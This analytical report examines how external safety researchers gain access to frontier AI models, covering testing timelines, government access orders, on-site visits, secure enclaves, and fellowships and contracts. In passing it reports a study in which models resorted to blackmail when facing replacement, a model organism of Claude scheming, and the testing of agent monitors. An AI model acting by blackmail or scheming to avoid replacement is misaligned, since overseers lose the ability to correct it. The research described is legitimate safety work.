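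OpenAI was therefore willing to let a safety organisation use an unreleased model under weaker safeguards than customers had. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and OpenAI wanted the evaluation, so a university laboratory might not be able to get the same model for its own project.

### How long evaluators get

Evaluators usually have less time than business partners. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had disclosed. Claude did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures are a rough guide:

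| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | About a week |
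| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many evaluations have no published duration, so these examples may not be typical. Of them, only METR's test of GPT-5 comes close to the EU code's 20 business days. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks, or about 45 working days, before Mythos 5 replaced it. Some of the difference between their access time and safety researchers' is reasonable, because pre-release tests have to finish before the release, while partners can keep working for as long as the model is available. But that explanation doesn't apply to a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic wasn't planning to release generally.

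Evaluators also often share a single API endpoint with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps, according to Axios, which doesn't specify the caps. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies provide access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that depends on this goodwill may hesitate to demand another week of testing.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, even though selected organisations then received the model. The refusal looks like strong evidence for the critics, since AISI had tested earlier Claude models. But AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after losing control of models in July, so Anthropic may have had a containment reason that didn't apply to its customers.

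### When the government set the limit

The US government forced some refusals of access in mid-2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to switch off both models for all customers. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that this was because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality.

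Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It disagreed with the order because the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Regardless of who was right, a British evaluator with perfect security still couldn't have used the models while the order was in force.

Two weeks later the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reports. Around 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. But AP's *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) reports that only American organisations approved by the federal government regained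 access to Mythos 5.

OpenAI's case was less formal. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. After CAISI tested the model further, OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July.

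Officials disputed that they had given permission. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government previews of powerful models, for up to 30 days before broader release, and barred mandatory licensing. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). But it had just seen the government force a rival's models offline, so it may not have felt very free to refuse.

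The government caused only part of the wait for a public Mythos-class model from Anthropic. From the Glasswing announcement on 7 April until 1 July, researchers without special access could use such a model for only about three days, between Fable's launch and the government's order. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview generally caused the first nine weeks of the wait, and the order added nearly three more. The total is close to the three-month delay in Nardo's projections, though those projections assume much more capable models.

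Government involvement also makes later decisions harder to judge. According to RUSI's essay, the June order relies on a classified threshold for deciding which models it covers. Outsiders can't check that threshold the way they can check a developer's published criteria. A researcher who is refused access to Mythos 5 today may not know whether Anthropic or the government was responsible.

### Reasons to treat customers differently

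The strongest defence of Glasswing is that it was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers could use Mythos-class models, which Anthropic expected other companies to have within 6 to 12 months. In the first two months, its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Few alignment projects could promise such a quick and measurable benefit, so Anthropic had good reason to give organisations such as water companies access before academic researchers.

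But this is a reason to prefer one use of the model over another, and has little to do with how secure the applicants were. Nardo observed that Glasswing was a list of organisations with critical infrastructure, not the most secure ones, and that even the best security in the world wouldn't have got a safety nonprofit onto it. The June security requirements don't contradict this, because they applied to organisations Anthropic had already selected for other reasons. Nardo nevertheless reports that senior staff at AI companies thought better security was outsiders' best route to access.

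Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover substantial use during the preview, so many partners initially paid for little of their use. This weakens another possible defence of their early access, that they paid for it. After the credits, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a project with 5,000 runs of 20,000 tokens each would cost at most $12,500, so $100 million in credits could have paid for 8,000 such projects.

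Cost is therefore a poor reason to refuse a few small projects. It becomes a stronger one if outside groups want to spend billions of dollars on AI labour, as Nardo expects. Chips that run their experiments can't also serve customers or train models, and a developer might not have enough to spare at any reasonable price.

Liability could justify treating customers and safety researchers differently. A large bank can pay for damage that would bankrupt a small nonprofit, and a developer may think that a partner with more to lose will be more careful. Anthropic hasn't published the liability terms for Glasswing, so outsiders can't tell how much its partners would owe. A philanthropic funder could agree to cover some of a nonprofit's losses. But neither source of money would undo a serious cyberattack, so preventing one matters more.

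Developers can also serve some customers without letting them prompt the model. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. A Claude Security customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Critics who compare customers' access with safety researchers' access therefore shouldn't count these customers, since most safety researchers need to write their own prompts.

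### Where the comparison stops

Developers have a weak security argument for refusing safety researchers sampling access to models that some customers already use. Anthropic let around 200 organisations use Mythos Preview before it had a public model of that class. Including a few safety groups under the same security requirements and through the same interface would have added little risk. Most wouldn't have needed Mythos 5's looser cyber safeguards either. Anthropic could still have refused them because it lacked capacity or thought defenders should come first, but it would then have had to justify those priorities rather than cite the risk of theft.

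The argument is weaker for a group with poor security, and it doesn't cover every unreleased model. A developer may share a nearly finished model with customers but withhold an early checkpoint or a model it has deliberately trained to misbehave. Customers' use of the nearly finished model isn't evidence that the withheld models are safe to share.

Glasswing's partners didn't receive white-box access to Mythos Preview. They used the model through Anthropic's API or cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank looking for flaws in its software has no use for a model's activations or gradients, so its access can't show whether a developer could safely share them.

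The cloud companies are the closest commercial comparison for access to the weights, because some of their platforms presumably run the model on their own machines. But they have large security teams and long-term contracts that few research groups could match. Outside researchers seeking white-box access are better compared with the developer's own researchers and contractors, some of whom already study the model's internals.

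## On-site work and secure computing environments

The simplest way to let an outside researcher study a model's internals is to bring them into the building to work on company machines, as the developer's own researchers do. The developer can also run approved operations for a remote researcher, or put the model and the researcher's tests together in a secure enclave. All three arrangements make the weights hard to copy, but they differ a lot in what else the researcher learns and how many experiments the researcher can run.

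### Working on the developer's premises

Before a visit, the developer and the evaluator agree on a question and on the files, systems and staff the researcher needs to answer it. The developer screens the researcher, then issues a company laptop and a temporary account that gives access only to those systems. Charnock and colleagues also suggest document review rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections from other devices. Other industries routinely use such measures, and the examples Charnock and colleagues cite include guidance from banking and medicines regulators.

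During the visit, the researcher reads documents and runs experiments on the developer's laptop. The developer can block uploads and memory sticks, record what the researcher opens, and check any notes before the researcher leaves the building. At the end, the researcher returns the laptop, the account expires, and the developer reviews the report for secrets.

Having evaluators work on-site on a supervised laptop prevents bulk copying and protects the developer from the evaluator's careless security practices. METR lost an API key in March 2026 because a researcher had put it on a personal cloud server, which can't happen with a key that exists only on a supervised laptop. But the researcher still remembers what they read. The developer can also see everything the researcher does, including the test questions, which is a problem if the evaluator wants to reuse them on the company's next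 model.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". METR also lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which one of its staff tested some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

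OpenAI restricted publication more tightly than access. It received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important. The two organizations expected future exercises to be more transparent.

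A shorter visit that summer had better terms in this respect. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days on OpenAI's premises studying the attack on Hugging Face. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Such a statement reveals no secrets, so it's hard to see a good security reason for an agreement to forbid it.

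That visit also shows how slow on-site work can be. It was planned for two days, but the data had limitations, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. A researcher who finds a gap in the data after going home can't just send another query.

Supervision takes a lot of staff time. The three-week pilot covered 16 working days, so if a separate employee had escorted each of the two researchers full-time, OpenAI would have used 32 working days of staff time. OpenAI hasn't published the real figure, and one employee might have escorted both. Hosting 50 researchers all year would take 50 employees with one escort per researcher, or five in a supervised room with one employee for every ten researchers.

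The researchers also have to travel, which is harder for a university group with teaching duties than for a specialist evaluator. The system may also change while they are studying it. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the pilot, so METR and Redwood assessed the system as it was on and before 21 July.

### Running approved operations from outside

A research interface avoids the travel and most of the supervision that on-site work requires, because the model stays on the developer's servers and the researcher sends requests remotely.

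PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, is designed for this kind of remote work. *OpenMined*, an entry on the UK government's website, describes how a company loads information about its algorithms onto a server, which an outside researcher can query without seeing the information. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, describes an evaluator using PySyft to analyse a language model's private training data. The evaluator first studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents, and then wrote a query to run on the real data.

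The same procedure could work for studying a model's internals. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a model contains a signal that the model is lying. They write code to train a probe, test it on a mock model and submit it. The developer checks the code, runs it on the real model and returns the probe's accuracy.

The amount of data that leaves the developer can be tiny compared with the amount the experiment uses. Take 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, and an invented model whose internal state at each layer is a list of 10,000 numbers, each taking two bytes. The activations from one layer then take up

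10,000 × 500 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 100 gigabytes

The probe is a list of 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes, and its accuracy is a single number. Even if every byte of a probe described the weights, which it doesn't, a thief would need 50 million probes to copy a one-terabyte model. But the length of the list would reveal the model's width, so a developer that wants to keep the width secret should return only the accuracy.

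Checking each request separately isn't quite enough, because a researcher could combine many harmless answers into something more revealing. The developer can deal with this by capping a project's total output as well as the output of each query.

The developer also needs staff to build the interface and review unusual code, but once it has approved an operation, researchers can repeat it thousands of times without asking again. The larger disadvantage is that researchers have to trust the developer. They can't see whether its server ran the code on the right model, and the developer can read their prompts.

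### How a secure enclave works

Enclaves were developed for a similar problem in cloud computing. The company that owns a machine can normally read whatever is on it, and could run a different program from the one the customer asked for. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave makes both much harder.

An enclave protects data by encrypting everything it holds in memory. The chip creates a new key when the enclave starts, keeps it inside dedicated hardware, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the machine and read its memory would find only encrypted data.

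Attestation proves which code the enclave is running. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As each piece of software loads, the machine calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs the list of hashes.

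Before sending any data, a researcher checks that:

1. the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate;
2. the report includes a random number the researcher has just supplied, so it can't be an old report that someone has saved;
3. every hash matches the software the researcher expects.

If S is the software in the enclave, H is the hash function and h* is the hash of the approved version, the third check is

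H(S) = h*

Software can pass this check and still be unsafe, so someone has to read the code and make sure, for example, that it has no remote login through which an administrator could change it later. It also helps if independent people can rebuild the software from its published source and get the same hash.

Two parties who distrust each other can use the same checks. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire confirms that the enclave is running that program before sending in a balance.

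In a safety evaluation, the developer sends the model's weights to the enclave, and the evaluator sends the test questions. Both approve the code, and the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power.

The developer's code is harder to handle than the weights, because it can reveal the model's architecture. If the developer hides the code, the evaluator can't be sure that the code doesn't copy the test questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer hide some lines while software confirms that those lines use only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two tables of numbers, for example, can't send a file over the internet.

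### From a test with GPT-2 to a commercial model

OpenMined tried using a secure enclave for AI evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used stand-ins for the real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced AISI's tests. The evaluator could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which wouldn't be acceptable for a secret model.

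The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, reviewing and approving the computation.

Google DeepMind announced the first trials with real secrets on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that until then, either the evaluator had to hand over its questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately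 tested the model with its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results of its test, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

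The trials were a real advance on 2024, but AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or check it all against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't independently rebuild the enclave's operating system. Google's own services, running on its cloud, signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the unreplaced functions and accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable when the secret being protected is a set of test prompts.

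The trials are weaker evidence on protecting the weights, because the weights never left Google's cloud. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also a small model that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and customers could already use it. In a harder test, a developer would send an unreleased model to an enclave on a government's or an evaluator's machines.

Even a perfect procedure would depend on secure hardware. Trask and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against the user, and that the chip's secrets never leak. The 2024 report notes that earlier secure hardware had flaws, including side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as timing. It also warns that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might reveal something about a model. A developer worried about attacks by the most capable states might therefore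 be willing to put a benchmark in an enclave, but not its best model.

Governments are still interested in privacy-preserving AI evaluations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that CAISI has signed a research agreement to use OpenMined's software. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

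### What enclaves cost

Encryption slows a model less than one might expect. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without encryption on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but testing both settings on the same machine is a sound method.

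| Work inside the enclave | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| One chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running a model with badly configured software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

If performance falls by 3%, a 30-day run takes about 31 days. If it falls by 40%, the run takes 50 days.

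Protection barely slows the calculations. The extra time goes into encrypting what passes between the processor and the AI chips, and among the chips. Each instruction sent to a chip took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a simplified test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long. Recording the whole sequence in advance let the chip replay it without waiting for separate instructions, which reduced the factor to 1.04.

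That matters for interpretability research, which Asad and Grunseid didn't test. A researcher who stops a model halfway through to read or change its activations may not be able to record the sequence in advance, and could face a slowdown closer to the higher figure. Unusual experiments are also harder to debug inside an enclave, because the protection disables Nvidia's detailed performance-tracing tools, which could leak information.

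The cost of spreading a model across several machines is a larger uncertainty. A machine with eight B200s has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable GPU memory (183 each), which is enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter but not at two. Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, and they describe enclaves that span many machines as future work. Asad and Grunseid expect encrypted transfers between machines to be harder to make efficient, but they didn't measure them. So there is no good public figure for the cost of running the largest internal models this way.

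The machine they tested improved considerably on the previous generation. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) simulated the encryption for several H100 chips and found that transfers between chips became a bottleneck in training.

Trask and colleagues name the human work of legal agreements and code review as the chief obstacle in 2026, ahead of computing cost. The software is also expensive to build. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy for OpenMined's work on PySyft and enclaves for frontier models. A developer can use the software this grant funded, but would still have to adapt its own code, which Google found too difficult to finish.

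### Which threats each arrangement stops

| Arrangement | Weights copied | Secrets remembered | Results disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Company devices and narrow accounts make copying difficult | Little protection if the researcher reads code or talks to engineers | The developer can review the report and redact it |
| Research interface | Strong protection if the developer limits total output | The researcher sees only outputs, which can still hint at the design | The developer sees each result and relies on a contract to limit publication |
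| Secure enclave | Strong protection unless the hardware or the approved code has a flaw | Good protection if the developer can hide its architecture | The parties choose who receives the results, but only a contract limits what the recipient does with them |

An enclave or interface can hide an idea from people who don't need it, but no room or enclave can stop a person remembering an idea they have seen. When an assessor does need the idea, as with the depth of Astra's computation, the developer has to rely on choosing a trustworthy person and writing a good contract.

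An enclave can also make misuse harder to detect. If the developer can't read the evaluator's prompts, it can't see whether someone is using a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack or collecting answers to train a rival. The developer could include an automatic filter and a usage limit in the code that both sides approve, but a filter that blocks dangerous requests would also block many safety tests. For a model without safeguards, a developer might reasonably prefer an interface it can monitor, even though the evaluator's prompts would be less private.

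Combining arrangements can cover some of these gaps. One of Hurel and colleagues' security principles is "assume breach", which means that a developer should plan as if an attacker has already got past one of its defences. For example, an on-site researcher could study the model through an interface, without an account on the servers that hold the weights. The researcher then couldn't copy the model even if the escort missed something.

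### Long research runs and short assessments

On-site work suits a short assessment that depends on documents, source code and conversations. For example, METR and Redwood examined one monitoring system in three weeks. On-site work would be a poor way to run a year of experiments, because the researcher would have to live near the office and the developer would have to keep supervising. A job could run overnight on the company's computers, but someone would have to come in to read the results.

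Of the three options, an interface is best for long automated research, because the researcher can start thousands of runs from anywhere and the developer can monitor them with software. It works especially well when the researcher wants to use an internal model to do research work. White-box experiments are also practical if they repeat a few approved operations. Inventing a new method is slower because each new kind of operation needs a review.

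Today's enclaves work best for fixed tests, such as a benchmark that an institute wants to keep secret. Open-ended research is difficult in them. If every code change took roughly as much human time as the 2024 trial did, a researcher who made 20 changes in a day would need nearly nine hours of approvals. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that enclaves still required all parties to be online at once, which is inconvenient for an evaluator in Singapore and a developer in California.

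A long run inside an enclave is possible if the code doesn't change. Research by AI agents is harder because an agent constantly writes and rewrites code, and nobody could approve each version. The parties could instead approve a closed workspace where the agent may run any code, with no internet connection and a strict limit on what comes out. This would also help contain the agent. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tried to alter its own test environment. But the hashes they describe are calculated as software loads, so catching a change halfway through a run would presumably take further checks.

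The limit on output would make failed experiments hard to diagnose, because the researcher would need detailed logs, which tend to contain secrets. One practical answer is for the researcher to spend the first week at the developer's office, reading the relevant code and debugging the experiment on the real model, then run the remaining months of work from home through the interface.

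## Fellows, contractors and seconded researchers

A developer can give an outside researcher a temporary place in or near the company instead of building a special interface. Fellowships, residencies and short contracts already do this to different degrees. The fellowships provide money and mentoring but no guaranteed access to internal models, so they can't replace outside access for a researcher who needs such a model. Residents and contractors can get much closer to the models, but they work for the developer during that time.

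### What the programmes offer

The Anthropic Fellows Program started in 2025 as a pilot with 10 to 15 places, and more than 200 people have since taken part, according to Anthropic. Anthropic researchers pitch safety projects that fit the company's priorities, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. The weekly stipend has more than doubled, from $2,100 for the first cohort to the $4,615 that Anthropic advertised for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027.

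OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in April. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI didn't announce the number of places. The pay and computing budget in the table below come from Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*.

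MATS, an educational nonprofit, pairs fellows with mentors at developers and independent groups. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers. Most projects follow a mentor's agenda, although MATS's *Summer 2026* describes one group of streams in which fellows can pitch their own.

OpenAI's residency is a temporary job. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* advertised full-time employment in one of the company's research teams, doing general AI research. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) reports that the programme looks for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience rather than machine-learning PhD students or employees of other AI labs. An established safety researcher is therefore an unlikely candidate.

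| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing budget | Who shapes the project | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $4,615 a week | About $15,000 a month | Mentors propose, fellows choose | Not promised |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Fellow and mentor, within OpenAI's priority areas | No |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work | Mostly the mentor | Not promised |
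| OpenAI Residency 2026 | 6 months | $18,300 a month, plus equity | Not stated | The research team | Probably, as an employee |

Anthropic, OpenAI and MATS do not say in their public descriptions who owns a fellow's work or who has to approve a paper. Anthropic and OpenAI want fellows to publish, so approval may usually be a formality. But a fellow with a result that embarrasses the host would need to know who decides whether it can be published.

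### Which models fellows can use

OpenAI says its safety fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems. Anthropic told its first fellows that every project would use publicly available APIs and open-source models. In its advert for the mid-2026 cohorts, and again in the January 2027 advert, Anthropic wrote that fellows would "primarily use external infrastructure". That leaves room for exceptions, but Anthropic hasn't specified whether they include unreleased models.

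Having a mentor at a developer doesn't necessarily give a fellow model access either. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list from around 2024 of what developers had done for outsiders, counts mentoring through MATS separately from model access. It records no outsiders with fine-tuning or deep access to frontier models at Google DeepMind, and only one, Ryan Greenblatt, at Anthropic. A mentor could presumably run an experiment on an internal model for a fellow, but would then decide which experiments were worth running.

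The fellows' working arrangements give the companies a reason for this caution. OpenAI's fellows can work remotely or in a Berkeley workspace run by Constellation, an organisation that has also hosted Anthropic's fellows. If both groups had access to internal models, they might use them at neighbouring desks, on networks neither company controlled.

Fellows have done a lot without internal models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on open-source tools for tracing some of the steps a language model takes towards an answer, which other researchers can now use on supported models. The main obstacle to working with stronger models is permission rather than money. At Mythos Preview's price, $15,000 a month would buy 120 million output tokens, enough for a serious project.

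### Greenblatt's contract with Anthropic

In 2024 Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. He was building a model organism of scheming and wanted to show Claude 3 Opus starting to scheme fairly naturally. He had done almost all of the work at Redwood. The access let him redo some experiments better and more simply and add new ones. Carson Denison and Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, collaborated with him. The project was later published, and he thought it had gone extremely well.

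Customers could already use Claude 3 Opus, so Greenblatt mainly needed deeper access to a public model. Employee-level access would normally include some unreleased models, but he hasn't described using any, and he generally won't discuss whether he has access to helpful-only models. His employee-level access has since ended.

With the agreement of Anthropic's communications team, Greenblatt published the confidentiality section of his contract, which he understood to be standard. Its main terms were:

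- He could use confidential information only for Anthropic's benefit, as far as his work required, and needed written permission each time he wanted to disclose any.
- Confidential information included anything non-public that he created through the work, as well as Anthropic's research, algorithms, business plans and staff pay.
- The duty continued after the contract ended, until the information became widely known without anyone breaching a duty of confidence.
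- US trade secrets law still allowed him to tell a government official or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected violation of the law.

Greenblatt said he had no non-disparagement obligation, so he was free to call Anthropic reckless. But he needed Anthropic's agreement to support the criticism with unpublished results from his own experiments. The exception for suspected lawbreaking wouldn't help a contractor who found that a model was dangerous but that the company had broken no law. To its credit, Anthropic let Greenblatt publish a study of scheming by its own model, though the contract terms he made public didn't oblige it to.

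A developer can give researchers early or deep access without employing them. *AI labs can boost external safety research* reports that OpenAI shared GPT-4 with a few safety researchers before its release, and in 2023 let academics including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang fine-tune it. One participant in the early-access programme recalled that it included about five to ten researchers, who had to keep the programme's existence secret. This secrecy protects a launch but also stops other researchers from applying.

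### Does contractor status remove the conflict of interest?

Greenblatt thought his arrangement could be a good model for safety research. An outside researcher with an employee's access would have fewer conflicts of interest than an employee, and the company would have less chance to control how people understood the research. He also hoped that more work at outside organisations would stop developers from duplicating each other's projects. He disclosed that Anthropic's communications team had checked his announcement.

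A critic replied that most of the conflict remains when a large company gives access to a small group or an individual. A contractor with a fixed term may want another contract, and one with an open-ended contract may worry that the company will end it. Even a researcher with no contract may avoid criticising a developer in the hope of getting access one day.

Greenblatt agreed that this was a problem for anyone whose research depends on a developer's models, but he didn't think contractor status made it much worse. He held no equity and had asked Anthropic to pay him as little as possible, though he couldn't arrange a token wage such as $1. He still thought that not being an employee and not holding equity substantially reduced the conflict. The two agreed that they were relying on intuition.

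They were partly talking about different incentives. A researcher who refuses equity doesn't lose money when bad news lowers the company's value, but still needs to be invited back. A longer contract would postpone that problem, and a rule against the developer withdrawing access over criticism would address it more directly. Greenblatt's later criticism of Astra is a poor test because his contract had been with Anthropic, not OpenAI.

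### What the developer gains

A developer worried about leaks can manage a contractor more easily than a remote research group. The contractor signs the company's confidentiality terms and can work with its existing tools, supervised by people who know the model. If the contractor also uses company devices, the added risk of theft is probably close to that of hiring one more employee. Staff can also correct mistaken assumptions about how the company trained a model before they appear in a paper.

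Fellowships also let a developer get to know people before trusting them with more access. Anthropic's selection process includes references, technical assessments and interviews. These mostly test research ability, so the company may learn more about a fellow's discretion by working with them for four months.

The developer can also benefit directly from the research. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards it deployed under ASL-3, one of its stricter safety standards.

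Fellows also produce work that is unflattering to the host. In another project, they tested 16 frontier models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where the models had access to email and sensitive information. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. The findings were bad publicity for Anthropic but also for its rivals, so publishing them was a weaker test of the programme's independence than publishing a fault found only in Claude would be.

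### How many fellows join the host

Anthropic reports that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work for it full-time on AI safety. If that share applies to all of the 200 or more participants, at least 70 people did so. In an earlier advert, the company reported that more than 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer. The two figures cover different sets of cohorts, so the gap between them doesn't show how many fellows declined offers.

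These programmes are partly a way to recruit staff. The same advert listed interest in a full-time role at Anthropic among the signs that an applicant might be a good fit, and OpenAI wanted residents to be open to staying. When it launched the residency, OpenAI said it had hired more than 20 people full-time in three years through its earlier mentorship programmes.

MATS is harder to assess. It reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier call for applications counted more than 200 alumni at organisations that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AISI, METR and Apollo Research, but gave no breakdown. These figures don't show how many joined a developer, let alone their own mentor's employer. But MATS clearly supplies independent groups too, and its alumni helped found Apollo.

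A fellow who hopes for a job offer has a reason not to annoy the people who might make it. Even the stipend, at $4,615 a week or about $240,000 over a full year, may be hard for a small nonprofit to match. These incentives can affect publication as well as morale, because a fellow can drop an awkward question long before anyone has to approve a paper.

The effect on independent groups depends on who the fellows are. Anthropic designed the first programme mainly for mid-career technical people moving into AI safety. When it hires one of them, METR and Redwood don't lose anyone, and the field may gain a researcher. Independent groups lose more when a developer hires an established evaluator. A nonprofit with two interpretability specialists could lose half its capacity in that area to one job offer, and the public would lose someone able to check the developer's claims from outside. Contract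 work doesn't always lead to a job with the host, however, as Greenblatt eventually joined METR.

An independent group could ask a developer not to hire the group's staff for, say, a year after a placement. That would protect the group but limit its employees' careers. Guaranteeing employees their old jobs and salaries when they return would be fairer to them, though a developer could still offer them more money.

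### Secondments to and from government institutes

A seconded researcher works temporarily for another organisation while still employed by their own. In principle this solves part of the problem with fellowships, because the researcher keeps their salary, has a job to return to, and doesn't need an offer from the host. A government institute could also use its own security vetting to reassure the developer.

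There doesn't seem to be a public secondment scheme between a frontier developer and a government AI institute. People move between them by changing jobs. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations in which its experts help Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in their safeguards without joining either company's staff.

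A secondment scheme would need rules about what happens after the secondment ends. If a government researcher returned from a developer under terms like Greenblatt's, they might be unable to use what they learned when the institute next tested that company's models. A secondment in the other direction would bring a developer's employee into an institute that holds rivals' confidential results. The institute could keep that person away from evaluations, but would then lose much of the benefit of having them.

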